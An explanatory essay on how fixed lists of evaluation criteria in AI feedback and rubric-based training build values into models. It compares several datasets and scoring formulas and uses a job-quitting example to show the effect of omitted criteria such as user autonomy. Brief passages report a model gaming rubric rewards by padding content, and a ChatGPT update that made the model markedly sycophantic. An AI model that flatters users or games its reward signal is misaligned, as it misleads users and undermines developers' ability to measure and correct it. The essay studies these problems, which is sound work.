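# Fixed lists of evaluation criteria in AI feedback tools and the values they build into models

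## What is a criteria menu, and in what sense does it choose values?

Companies that build AI assistants collect many judgments about the assistants' answers and use them both to measure a model and to train it. The judges, or *raters*, may be people or AI models standing in for people. Raters usually fill in a form that lists what to judge, such as accuracy, tone or safety, rather than writing freely about an answer. This fixed list is the *criteria menu*. Somebody writes it before any rater sees an answer, and training then moves the model towards answers that score well on it.

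A user asks an assistant whether to leave a stable job. One answer recommends resigning and gives reasons. Another covers the same ground (savings, notice period, the state of the job market) but leaves the choice to the user. The feedback form has three scales, for accuracy, completeness and safety. A rater who prefers the second answer because the decision belongs to the user can't record that reason on any of them. Respect for the user's right to decide is an *omitted consideration* on this form, meaning something raters care about but can't express through the menu.

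Questions like this one are common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that roughly 6% of sampled conversations sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers.

### How a judgment reaches the model

Training from feedback relies on a language model's ability to answer the same prompt in many different ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the developers score each one with their reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and those like the lower-rated ones less likely. The process then repeats.

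People cannot rate every answer that this process generates, so developers automate the rating. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) outlines the classic method. People compare two or more answers and pick the best or rank them. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, on those choices to predict the score a new answer would get. Raters who say only which answer is better, without naming criteria, give an *overall preference*.

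A newer method scores answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that is often weighted and often specific to one prompt. A *verifier*, itself a model, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen answers to each medical or scientific prompt, had another language model judge them against a rubric, and used the scores to update the model that wrote the answers.

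With either method, a rater's concern can influence the model only if it affects a score. In the job example, training uses three scores per answer. None of them measures respect for the user's choice, so training can raise or lower that respect only as a side effect, because qualities of an answer tend to occur together.

### What menus look like

Many menus consist of attribute scales, on which a rater scores or compares answers one named quality at a time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, fifteen annotators compared pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Checkboxes record only whether a listed merit or fault is present. The workers in the study by Wu and colleagues did something similar when they marked passages as irrelevant, repetitive, factually wrong or unverifiable, and noted where an answer left information out.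 Tags, which are looser still, are short labels such as "too long" that a rater attaches to an answer.

Rubrics are usually the most detailed criteria menus. Those used by Gunjal and colleagues had 7 to 20 items per prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no items. Even a rubric written anew for each prompt counts as a fixed menu, because the verifier that applies it cannot add or drop criteria.

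### Five decisions inside any menu

The most obvious decision is which criteria to list. Accuracy, completeness and safety are all reasonable to want from career advice, and a designer could defend each one without ever having considered the user's right to decide.

The designer must next decide how finely to divide each consideration. Suppose the designer replaces "completeness" with separate items for savings, health insurance and job prospects, and the form averages all its items. This *splitting effect* raises completeness from one third of the score to three fifths, although nobody has decided that it matters more. Real lists divide their subjects very finely. *QA-LIGN* (2025), a method for training models on written principles, has 14 headings under harmlessness and 13 each under helpfulness and honesty. Factual correctness appears under all three, as avoiding misinformation, accuracy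 and truthfulness, while none of the 40 headings names the user's right to decide. Whether the repetition gives factual correctness more weight depends on how the developers combine the scores.

The wording of a criterion can decide a case before any rater sees it. The relevance question in *PRIMEAPE* is which response "completes the user's request". If the request is "should I quit?", a rater could reasonably decide that only a yes or a no completes it, so the answer that leaves the choice open would lose. "Safety" is also open to interpretation. One rater may take it to mean the absence of dangerous instructions and rate both answers equally, while another may consider financial risk and mark down any answer that encourages resignation.

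Criteria also carry weights. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall. Avoiding a pitfall therefore counted three times as much as an optional merit. Weights can also be negative. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses negative weights to penalise behaviours. The item "tells the user what to do" would discourage verdicts on the job question if its weight were negative and encourage them if it were positive. Even when a form shows no weights, its criteria are still weighted, usually equally.

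The last decision is whether raters can answer outside the menu, through an "other" box, a free-text field or a "does not apply" button. Without the button, a rater who thinks safety has no bearing on the job question must still enter a number, and nothing distinguishes it from other ratings. Free text helps only if it affects the score. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 participants were given six ready-made criteria per prompt to rate from −10 to +10, and could add *write-in criteria* in their own words. Nobody else saw a participant's write-in, so only its author rated it. Write-ins do count toward the score, but less than they appear to on the form. The scoring rule for the full data gives more weight to criteria with more ratings, and a criterion with sixteen ratings counts twice as much as a write-in with the same average. Hitzig and colleagues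 also caution that the ready-made criteria may anchor participants or miss concerns that matter to them.

### Why the choice is hard to see

An analyst can count the questions that raters skip, but a check for missing values won't reveal a consideration that the menu omits. In the job example, the spreadsheet has columns for accuracy, completeness and safety, and every cell contains a number. Worse, raters may express the missing concern through another criterion. A rater who prefers the second answer because of that concern can give it an extra point for safety, and the data will then record a preference about safety that the rater never had.

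Agreement between raters can't show whether a list of criteria is missing something, although developers commonly treat it as a sign of quality. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two lay raters scored AI advice on three criteria after studying the same scoring guide and worked examples. Their agreement was high, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good evidence that they understood the three criteria alike. But both might also have had the same fourth concern in mind, which would not have changed the kappa values.

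Instructions can produce agreement among people whose opinions differ. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave its personal view, 0.15 in the group with only a short definition, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines. The guidelines replaced a question about the annotator's own view with a question about a rule, and it seems unlikely that they changed anyone's opinions in the course of 200 posts.

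The way the work is organised hides the choice further. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports fieldwork at two firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that label images for paying clients. Clients normally set the categories, and staff applied them as a technical matter. A project manager in Sofia who coordinated the marking of car damage in photographs did not know what the client wanted the marks for and had not asked. One project in Buenos Aires, which involved classifying vehicles at a petrol station, came without categories. The team quickly agreed on five types, but then had trouble deciding whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. They would have had little reason to ask these questions if the client had supplied a list. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting annotation work, adds that workers often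 regard the people who commission a task as better informed, because those people supplied the label scheme.

Users' ratings could easily be misleading on the job question, even though users might be expected to notice what raters cannot report. Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One of its examples is a person deciding whether to quit a job. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than the baseline. When there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, the thumbs-up rate was below the baseline. People who rate conversations are not a representative sample, and the classifier measured potential more than confirmed harm. Still, a user who is pleased to be told what to do will press thumbs-up at once,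 before any regret sets in.

### Three claims to keep apart

Critics of fixed lists tend to conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a menu is selective, which is true of every menu because any list is finite, and is not an objection by itself.

A stronger claim is that the menu changes what raters report. In the job example, raters given the three-scale form would favour different answers, or give different reasons, than similar raters given another form. Some evidence supports this. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing between pairs of answers picked the correct one 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% of the time with model-generated ones. A poor list can apparently mislead a capable person. But these people had been told to use the rubric, so the result does not show whether a list alters what they care about or only what they can act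 on. Chen and colleagues describe a related risk for AI judges, which is that naming some criteria lets the judge ignore everything else.

The strongest claim is that the menu changes what the model learns. This does not follow from the second claim, because a difference in ratings may disappear when developers average the ratings or mix them with other signals. Adding a criterion to the list also does not guarantee that the model learns it, because many current training methods compare the sampled answers to a prompt with one another. If the job form gained an item for respecting the user's choice, and all sixteen sampled answers ended with "but the decision is yours", every answer would pass. The item would then teach the model nothing, because it could not separate better answers from worse ones. The same would happen if every answer failed. In *RuACT* (2026), 60.88% of the prompt-criterion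 pairs examined were inactive in this sense.

There is also qualified evidence for the third claim. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on one generic list for all prompts worked worse than training on prompt-specific rubrics, and they attribute this to requirements the generic list missed. But the generic list also weighted all its items equally, so the two approaches differed in more than content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including content. Judges without the rubric rated the trained model better than its starting point on completeness but worse on every other quality they assessed.

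### Specification or oversight

A fixed menu can still be legitimate. A company that answers for its product has to decide how the product should behave, and a written list is one of the more honest ways to do it. Röttger and colleagues call this approach prescriptive, meaning that annotators apply one stated belief instead of their own. They count it as an advantage that other people can then read that belief and challenge it. Hitzig and colleagues make much the same case for explicit criteria. An overall preference also contains value judgments, but it gives an outsider much less to inspect.

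The argument is good if outsiders can see the list. Miceli and colleagues observed a car-damage project whose client would not let them publish its labels, which it regarded as a strategic advantage.

Designers may leave a criterion out deliberately. Those building a tool that summarises contracts, for example, have little reason to score respect for the user's life choices. Even for the job question, reasonable people differ, since some users want a straight answer and may find a list of considerations evasive. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced a policy, with which one may disagree, that ChatGPT should help users think through a question such as whether to break up with a boyfriend rather than answer it. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. It named preserving user autonomy as a further principle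 of good guidance and explicitly left it for future research.

A list can also omit a criterion unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. Those evaluations generally looked good, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The omission was an oversight rather than a specification, because the people who wrote the tests themselves valued what was missing.

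The three scales on the job form would look the same whether their author considered the user's right to decide and left it out or never thought of it. Only a record of what the author considered would show which happened, and most forms do not include one.

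## Which criteria do feedback tools offer, and who chose them?

At first, the researchers who trained a model usually also wrote its menu of criteria. Doctors, labelling contractors and language models now do some of that work. The criteria have changed less than who writes them. Of the seven menus compared here, four apply one fixed list to every answer. All four include some form of accuracy, but none of them includes the user's right to decide.

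*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) contains the oldest of the four lists. About 40 contractors used it to judge answers from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with evidence from Google Search. For *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States score answers on five attributes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 models about subjects they chose and rated the replies with sliders.

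The other three menus have different criteria for each prompt. HealthBench, an OpenAI test made of health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write roughly 110,000 rubrics. The data-labelling company Scale AI offers tasks in which a contributor writes the criteria on the spot, and its *Rubrics* documents the format.

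| Menu | Criteria | Number and format | Who wrote them | "Other" or free-text field | Did the ratings train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Overall quality, following instructions, invented facts, harmful content, opinions, moral judgments | One 1–7 score and 11 yes/no items | OpenAI researchers | None among the listed fields | Rankings of the same answers did; the yes/no items did not |
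| Sparrow, from Glaese and colleagues | Stereotypes, harassment, posing as human, misinformation, relevance | 23 rules, each kept or broken | DeepMind researchers, with legal and other experts | Two catch-all rules | Yes |
| HelpSteer, from Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Five scales from 0 to 4 | NVIDIA researchers | None in the guidelines | Yes |
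| PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues | Values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity, creativity, helpfulness | Seven sliders, plus an overall score | Mainly academic researchers | "Not applicable" option, written feedback, and an "Other" box in an earlier survey | The team released them for others to use |
| HealthBench, from *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* | Specific to each health conversation | A rubric for each of 5,000 conversations, under five axes | Physicians | Physicians word the criteria; graders apply them | HealthBench is a test, not a training set |
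| RubricHub, from Li and colleagues | Specific to each prompt | About 110,000 weighted rubrics | Language models, following the researchers' rules | None; software does the scoring | Yes |
| Rubric tasks, from Scale AI | Specific to each prompt | Each criterion rated as having no, minor or major issues | The contributor | Written justification | The documentation does not say |

### What raters did with the lists

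OpenAI's eleven yes/no items cover failures of both skill and conduct. Contractors marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction or contained made-up facts, and also whether it contained violence, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI trained the reward model only on contractors' rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt, not on these marks. But contractors ranked the answers after going through the items for each one, so the items may have influenced the rankings. OpenAI's researchers did not test this, and wrote that the effect of instructions and interface designs needed more study.

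The list also leaves out how much each item should count. While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it reversed the order. Someone who saw only the form could not have told which instruction applied.

Sparrow's raters tried to steer the chatbot into breaking one rule at a time, then reported whether it had. The team used these reports to train a model to predict violations, and used its predictions alongside raters' overall preferences to train Sparrow. A rater's judgment on a single rule could therefore change the chatbot, which an InstructGPT rater's tick could not do directly.

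Two of Sparrow's rules are catch-alls. One covers hateful language that fits none of the more specific rules. The other prohibits any statement that could be considered harmful, and was added for an experiment comparing general rules with detailed ones. Such rules let raters flag a harm that isn't listed, but the resulting data doesn't record which harm they had in mind.

Neither end of HelpSteer's complexity and verbosity scales is defined as better. On the complexity scale, 0 means language that a child can follow, and 4 means expert language that some readers may not understand. When Wang and colleagues used the trained model, they requested a 4 on all five attributes, including complexity and verbosity, unless they were testing something else. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering a model's behaviour without retraining it, instead uses the same verbosity attribute to steer towards shorter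 answers. Because the scales are neutral, whoever uses the data decides which direction to favour, and the raters have no say.

PRISM gave its participants the most freedom. They could mark a slider as not applicable, and after each conversation they wrote an average of 29 words on what had been good, bad or missing. They received no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The sliders recorded scores without displaying them, because Kirk and colleagues did not want earlier scores to influence later ones.

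In a survey before the conversations, the same participants rated how important each quality was, and 332 of them, or 22%, also used a box marked "Other". That percentage is a poor measure of how many people found something missing, because some may have restated a listed quality in their own words and others may have had a concern but left the box empty. But it shows that a sizeable minority will write something if they can, even after many ready-made questions.

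The survey also suggests that qualities most people want are easy to put on a fixed list. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100 in importance, with fairly little disagreement, and all three are common on other lists. The importance of a model reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Of the four fixed lists, only PRISM's has an item for the rater's own values.

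### From researchers to doctors, contractors and models

In describing InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged, "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They influenced the model by drafting the contractors' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases. They also named other influences, including the contractors themselves and the customers whose prompts they used.

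DeepMind's team relied more on outside material. Its harm rules draw on published classifications of harmful language, and an in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The team consulted Wikipedia for the rule on conspiracy theories. The researchers based the helpfulness rules on problems they had seen in an earlier version of the chatbot, which repeated itself and went off topic. They wrote that users and affected groups should have more say in future rules.

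OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries to write the criteria in HealthBench. Their expertise clearly improves criteria such as whether an answer recognises an emergency, which an AI researcher could easily get wrong. But physicians are only one party to a medical conversation. A patient might add that the answer should mention cost or set out the options before recommending one, and it is hard to know how often a doctor would think to include such criteria.

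Software can also generate new criteria modeled on those written by experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a method for generating rubrics automatically, uses some of the HealthBench conversations for training, and compares the results with the physicians' lists. A generator that imitates the physicians well would also leave out anything they tended to omit.

RubricHub uses language models instead of people to write the individual criteria. One model drafts a rubric from a question, a reference answer and a set of principles. Other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write their own drafts, and a further step merges the drafts and removes duplicates. A model then compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria that distinguish an exceptional answer from an excellent one. Rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria, although the principles recommend at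 most 25.

Nearly all thirteen principles concern the form of a rubric. For example, a rubric should give similar scores whoever applies it, and each criterion should test one thing and rest on observable evidence. Values enter mainly through the drafting instructions and the reference answer. The instructions call for cautions on risky topics and for balanced advice, "mirroring" the reference answer where applicable. The model must also cover everything needed to recreate that answer's strengths.

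The reference answer could therefore determine the criteria for the question about leaving a stable job. If it leaves the choice to the user, the model may well write a criterion that rewards leaving the choice open. If it recommends resigning and gives good reasons, the criteria will probably reward those reasons. Li and colleagues reduce the influence of any one model by combining several, but this helps less if the models share a tendency or work from similar reference answers.

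The choice of rubrics had a large effect on training. Li and colleagues took the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, replaced the rubrics with their own, and trained the same starting model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. The questions were the same, so the rubrics probably caused the difference. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and no patients judged the answers, so the gain may partly reflect a closer match between two long lists of medical content.

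RubricHub also includes a prompt that produces only penalties. But all the criteria had positive weights in the medical and scientific data that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* took from RubricHub.

In Scale AI's format, the contributor writes the criteria, and a worked example shows how much discretion this involves. A user asks for some names and dollar amounts in a table, sorted by name. The contributor's criteria are a formatted table, alphabetical order and bold headers. The user never mentioned bold headers, and the example labels that criterion "implicit", which could describe either a fair guess at what the user would like or the contributor's own taste. Clients can also add their own rating dimensions, so the contributor doesn't decide everything that gets rated.

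Some consumer chatbots offer a smaller set of criteria, a short list of reasons shown after a thumbs-down. Their users have an advantage over InstructGPT's contractors because they are judging answers to their own questions, while the contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted from the prompt alone. But a list that appears only after a thumbs-down records nothing about bad answers that pleased the user.

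### Four considerations that seldom appear

None of the four fixed lists has an item for respecting the user's own decision, though some items touch on it. On the InstructGPT form, "you should resign" would probably count as expressing an opinion. Sparrow's rule against financial advice might discourage the same answer if it relied on the user's savings. Under Sparrow's medical and legal rules, the chatbot should suggest a doctor or a lawyer, which protects people from bad advice but has little to do with whose decision it is. On HelpSteer, the balanced answer could even score lower than "you should resign", because full marks for helpfulness require complete alignment with the spirit of the prompt, and a rater might read the prompt as a request for a verdict. A PRISM participant who cares about autonomy could use the slider for values, but nobody could tell from the score which value the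 participant had in mind.

The lists cover effects on other people mostly through items about offensive language. InstructGPT has an item for denigrating a protected class, and Sparrow has rules against stereotypes, threats and insults. Advice can also harm people it never mentions, such as a family that depends on the user's salary. Of the items on the fixed lists, Sparrow's general rule against harm comes closest to covering this. OpenAI's written instructions went further than its form and covered damage to property, institutions and the environment. But when two answers were harmful in different ways, OpenAI told contractors to ask which was more likely to hurt the end user.

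Criteria about long-run effects on the user are rarer still, probably because a rater sees one conversation and cannot know what happens a year later. Sparrow partly solves this with rules that raters can check within a conversation. One reads "Do not build a relationship to the user", and others forbid the chatbot to claim a body, feelings or a life history. The team based these rules on research warning that people may rely too much on systems that seem human. The rules serve as a proxy for dependence, which raters can't observe, but they help only to the extent that seeming human causes it. A chatbot could follow all four and still make a user dependent by taking every decision for them.

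The older lists approach fairness between viewpoints mainly by discouraging opinions. InstructGPT's contractors recorded whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, and Sparrow was not allowed to claim opinions. An answer can avoid both opinions and moral judgments and still give one side of a dispute three paragraphs and the other a sentence. PRISM's diversity slider comes closer to measuring fairness between viewpoints, at least when raters take it to mean diversity of views. RubricHub's drafting instructions call for a balanced discussion of pros and cons when an answer makes recommendations. This is probably the most direct provision in any of these lists, but a summary of a political controversy may not make any recommendations, in which case the provision doesn't apply.

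Menus with prompt-specific criteria are harder to check in this way. HealthBench groups its criteria under five axes, so a criterion about respecting a patient's refusal of treatment could fall under one of them without appearing in any overview. Someone would have to search the rubrics to find out how often such criteria occur.

### The reasons developers give

Developers explain what they included more often than what they left out. Wang and colleagues gave a reason for each of HelpSteer's four specific attributes. They included correctness and coherence because users can't trust an answer without them, complexity because people tend to trust experts more, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer answers. The last two reasons are weaker. Expert-sounding language can lead people to trust content that doesn't deserve it, and the preference for longer answers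 was one of the distortions the project set out to correct.

The three older company projects also deliberately left out some criteria. OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. DeepMind left out doxing, the publication of someone's private details, because the team could not see how to turn it into a rule. NVIDIA rejected creativity and humour, which an earlier volunteer dataset had measured, reasoning that they do not help with tasks such as classifying text and could be out of place in business.

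Two of these three criteria were left out because of doubts about whether raters could apply them. DeepMind kept its rules short so that raters could apply them, and had raters consider no more than five at once. RubricHub requires observable evidence and consistent scores, which also favors criteria that are easy to apply. This preference largely explains why criteria about long-run effects are so rare. It does not explain why autonomy is missing as a criterion, because seeing whether an answer tells the user what to do is about as easy as seeing whether it expresses a moral judgment.

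A likelier explanation is the work that the developers had in mind. Only 3.9% of the prompts in one InstructGPT test set asked for advice. NVIDIA collected extra prompts for rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions from a supplied text. Few of these tasks involve a decision that belongs to the user. None of the three teams presented its list as complete, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that theirs would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

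However, lists tend to stay in use beyond the tasks that shaped them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the five attributes for a new set of conversations, and *ORBIT* still used three of them in 2026. Reuse makes datasets easier to compare and saves the work of writing new guidelines. It also repeats the original list's omissions in settings where the reasons for them may no longer apply.

NVIDIA's researchers looked for signs that their list had missed something. In the first dataset, the four specific attributes together accounted for 73% of the variation in overall helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues regarded as comprehensive. This is weaker evidence of a complete list than it seems, because raters scored helpfulness and the other attributes in the same task. The guidelines also define a correct answer partly as one that covers everything the user required, which is close to a definition of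 helpfulness. The remaining 27% could be noise or omitted considerations, and the calculation can't separate the two.

Helpfulness was also the only broad scale where raters could have expressed a concern that wasn't listed. In *HelpSteer2*, its correlation with correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the two scores always rise and fall together. At 0.94, the helpfulness score adds little information to the correctness score. The prompts and answers had also changed, so the list of criteria may not have caused the increase.

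A later study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), had annotators explain why they preferred one answer to another and used a language model to check the explanations for 24 factors from earlier research, such as politeness and empathy. Factors close to the HelpSteer attributes came up in 90.1% of cases, stylistic ones in 5.9% and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. The researchers concluded that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance, but it may equally have taught annotators which reasons to write down. The 24 factors were also a fixed list, and none covered autonomy, so the analysis had no category for an explanation that the decision belonged to the user.

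## How do ticks and scores become a training signal?

A feedback form may collect a dozen judgments about one answer, but most training methods need a single number. Developers decide how to turn the judgments into that number, largely after the raters have finished. Some train a separate model to detect each kind of error that raters marked. Others fit a model to raters' scores on named attributes, or have a verifier check the answer against a rubric and add up the results. With each method, developers make some choices that raters might have wanted a say in.

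### Marked errors

In 2023, Wu and colleagues studied questions that need a short paragraph to answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. A small language model wrote answers from Wikipedia passages, and fifteen workers marked three types of error: irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; wrong or unsupported facts; and missing information, which could apply only to a whole answer.

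The researchers then trained one reward model per type. The relevance model splits an answer into parts of sentences and gives each part +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factual model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model gives the entire answer one score. Training multiplies the scores by 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, then adds them up. It also subtracts a penalty if the model being trained drifts too far from its original way of writing.

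The paper illustrates this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The wrong sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, so training discourages it. The correct one gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. A reward model trained on overall preferences gives the same answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

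The method did somewhat better than training on overall preferences from the same workers. On 200 test questions, workers found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, even though the other model had been trained on overall preferences.

Several decisions affected how workers' marks counted toward the final sum. The form offered five kinds of error for marked passages, but the researchers merged them into two, so repetition and irrelevance counted as the same kind. They discarded relevance marks shorter than five words, because most carried little information or came from workers who were being very strict. Every remaining error of a given type counted equally, so workers could not report that one false sentence was dangerous and another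 trivial. Workers did grade missing information as an answer, major background or minor background, but the completeness model was trained on the corrected answers they wrote, not on these grades.

The researchers also chose the weights, looking for values that let all three rewards rise during training. They then trained two more versions, changing only the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Length compared with default |
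|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 76% |
| 0.3 (default) | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 111% |

The reward models did this scoring themselves, but the researchers read 30 examples and found the same pattern in 24. In one example, the question was when the French joined the American Revolution. The version with the highest relevance weight covered the secret supplies of 1775, the treaty of 1778 and the help from Spain and the Dutch. The default version added that Britain declared war on France in March 1778.

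The least expected result is that the share of sentences without a factual error rose by ten percentage points as the weight on relevance fell, even though the weight on facts stayed at 0.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalises background material, which the language model takes from the passages and tends to get right. When they removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. The scoring rule probably contributed, because every error-free sentence earns points and a long answer has more such sentences.

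Wu and colleagues present adjustable weights as an advantage because a developer can use one set of marks to build a concise model for some users and a thorough one for others. The workers who made the marks did not choose the weights, and would have struggled to foresee that weighting relevance more heavily would lead to more factual errors.

### Attribute scores

NVIDIA's researchers used regression to fit a reward model to the five attribute scores, each from 0 to 4, that raters had given in *HelpSteer2*. For each answer the model outputs five numbers, and training reduces the average squared difference between them and the raters' scores:

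error = average of (predicted score − rater's score)²

Because the difference is squared, predicting 3 where a rater gave 2 adds 1 to the error, and predicting 4 adds 4. Squaring also pulls predictions towards the average score. If half the raters gave an answer 0 and the other half gave it 4, the prediction with the smallest error would be 2, even though no rater chose that score.

NVIDIA removed much of this disagreement before training. At least three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were far apart. The researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. If the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, they dropped the prompt and both its answers, although they acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preference as well as mistakes. About half of all annotations never reached the dataset. A rater with a considered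 but unusual view was therefore more likely than others to have their scores left out.

Separate scores do have an advantage. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model that learns only which answer people prefer may reward length itself. A model that must also predict verbosity has to distinguish length from helpfulness.

The five numbers must still become one. To pick good and bad examples for one of their training runs, the researchers used this sum:

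0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity did not affect it. But when the researchers tested the same reward model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, they added 0.55 × complexity and subtracted 0.4 × verbosity.

Suppose two answers both score 3 for helpfulness, 4 for coherence and 2 for complexity. The long one scores 4 for both correctness and verbosity, while the short one scores 3 for correctness and 1 for verbosity. The long answer gets the higher total in the sum with three terms, 6.95 to 6.15, but the short one does in the sum with five terms, 6.85 to 6.45.

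The project handled verbosity differently when it trained a model to write answers with requested attribute scores. The researchers requested a score of 2 for verbosity and complexity because this gave better results than the score of 4 they had used with the first HelpSteer dataset.

The weights came from a search for the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. The people who judged which RewardBench answers were better therefore helped decide how much correctness counts, while the raters who scored correctness did not.

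One training run used only one of the form's five scores, helpfulness. It treated the answer with the higher score as the better one and discarded ties, which left 7,221 pairs out of roughly 10,100. The reward model learned to predict all five scores, but not the form's pass or fail for safety or its checkboxes for faults such as repetition, missing information or a request based on a false premise.

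Developers can also learn the weights from data. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that first learns to predict attribute scores. Its developers then freeze that part and train a second network to weight the scores so that the total matches people's overall preferences. This gives raters some influence over how much each attribute counts, but only for attributes already on the list.

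*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines training on overall preferences with training on attribute scores, so the overall preferences gradually shift the attribute scores. That may improve the total score, but the "correctness" score would partly reflect judgments that were not about correctness.

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses an AI judge to score the same five attributes from 0 to 9. The judge is instructed to treat complexity and verbosity as descriptions rather than targets. The human reference scores are the old scores doubled, so a person's top mark of 4 becomes 8 out of 9.

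### Rubric scores

For rubrics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that turns a verifier's decisions into a reward and allows for both merits and faults:

R = (Σ w × g over merits + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over faults) ÷ (Σ |w| over all criteria)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and |w| is its absolute value. The value of g is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Showing merits and avoiding faults therefore both raise an answer's reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

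A rubric for the question about leaving a stable job might give a weight of 3 to covering savings, notice period and the job market, 1 to being brief, and −2 to telling the user what to do. A long answer that covers all the practical points and recommends resigning gets 3/6. A similar answer that leaves the choice open gets 5/6. The reply "It depends" also gets 3/6, since it is brief and doesn't tell the user what to do. Avoiding a fault earns points even when an answer does almost nothing else.

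*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a formula that subtracts points for faults, divides by the positive weights alone and raises any negative result to 0. Under this formula, the three replies score 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4. For any one prompt, the two formulas rank answers in the same order, except where the cut-off at 0 applies. A long, uninformative answer that orders the user to resign would get −2/4, and a brief one −1/4, so both end up at 0. When the result is below 0 before the cut-off, neither further faults nor small merits change the final score.

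If every weight is positive, the half of the first formula that deals with faults has no effect. If the weights are also equal, the reward is simply the share of criteria met:

s = (criteria met) ÷ m

where m is the number of criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use this version.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that all these sums also treat a rubric as an unordered checklist. An answer could earn points for clearly explaining a calculation even if it fails another criterion because the calculation is wrong.

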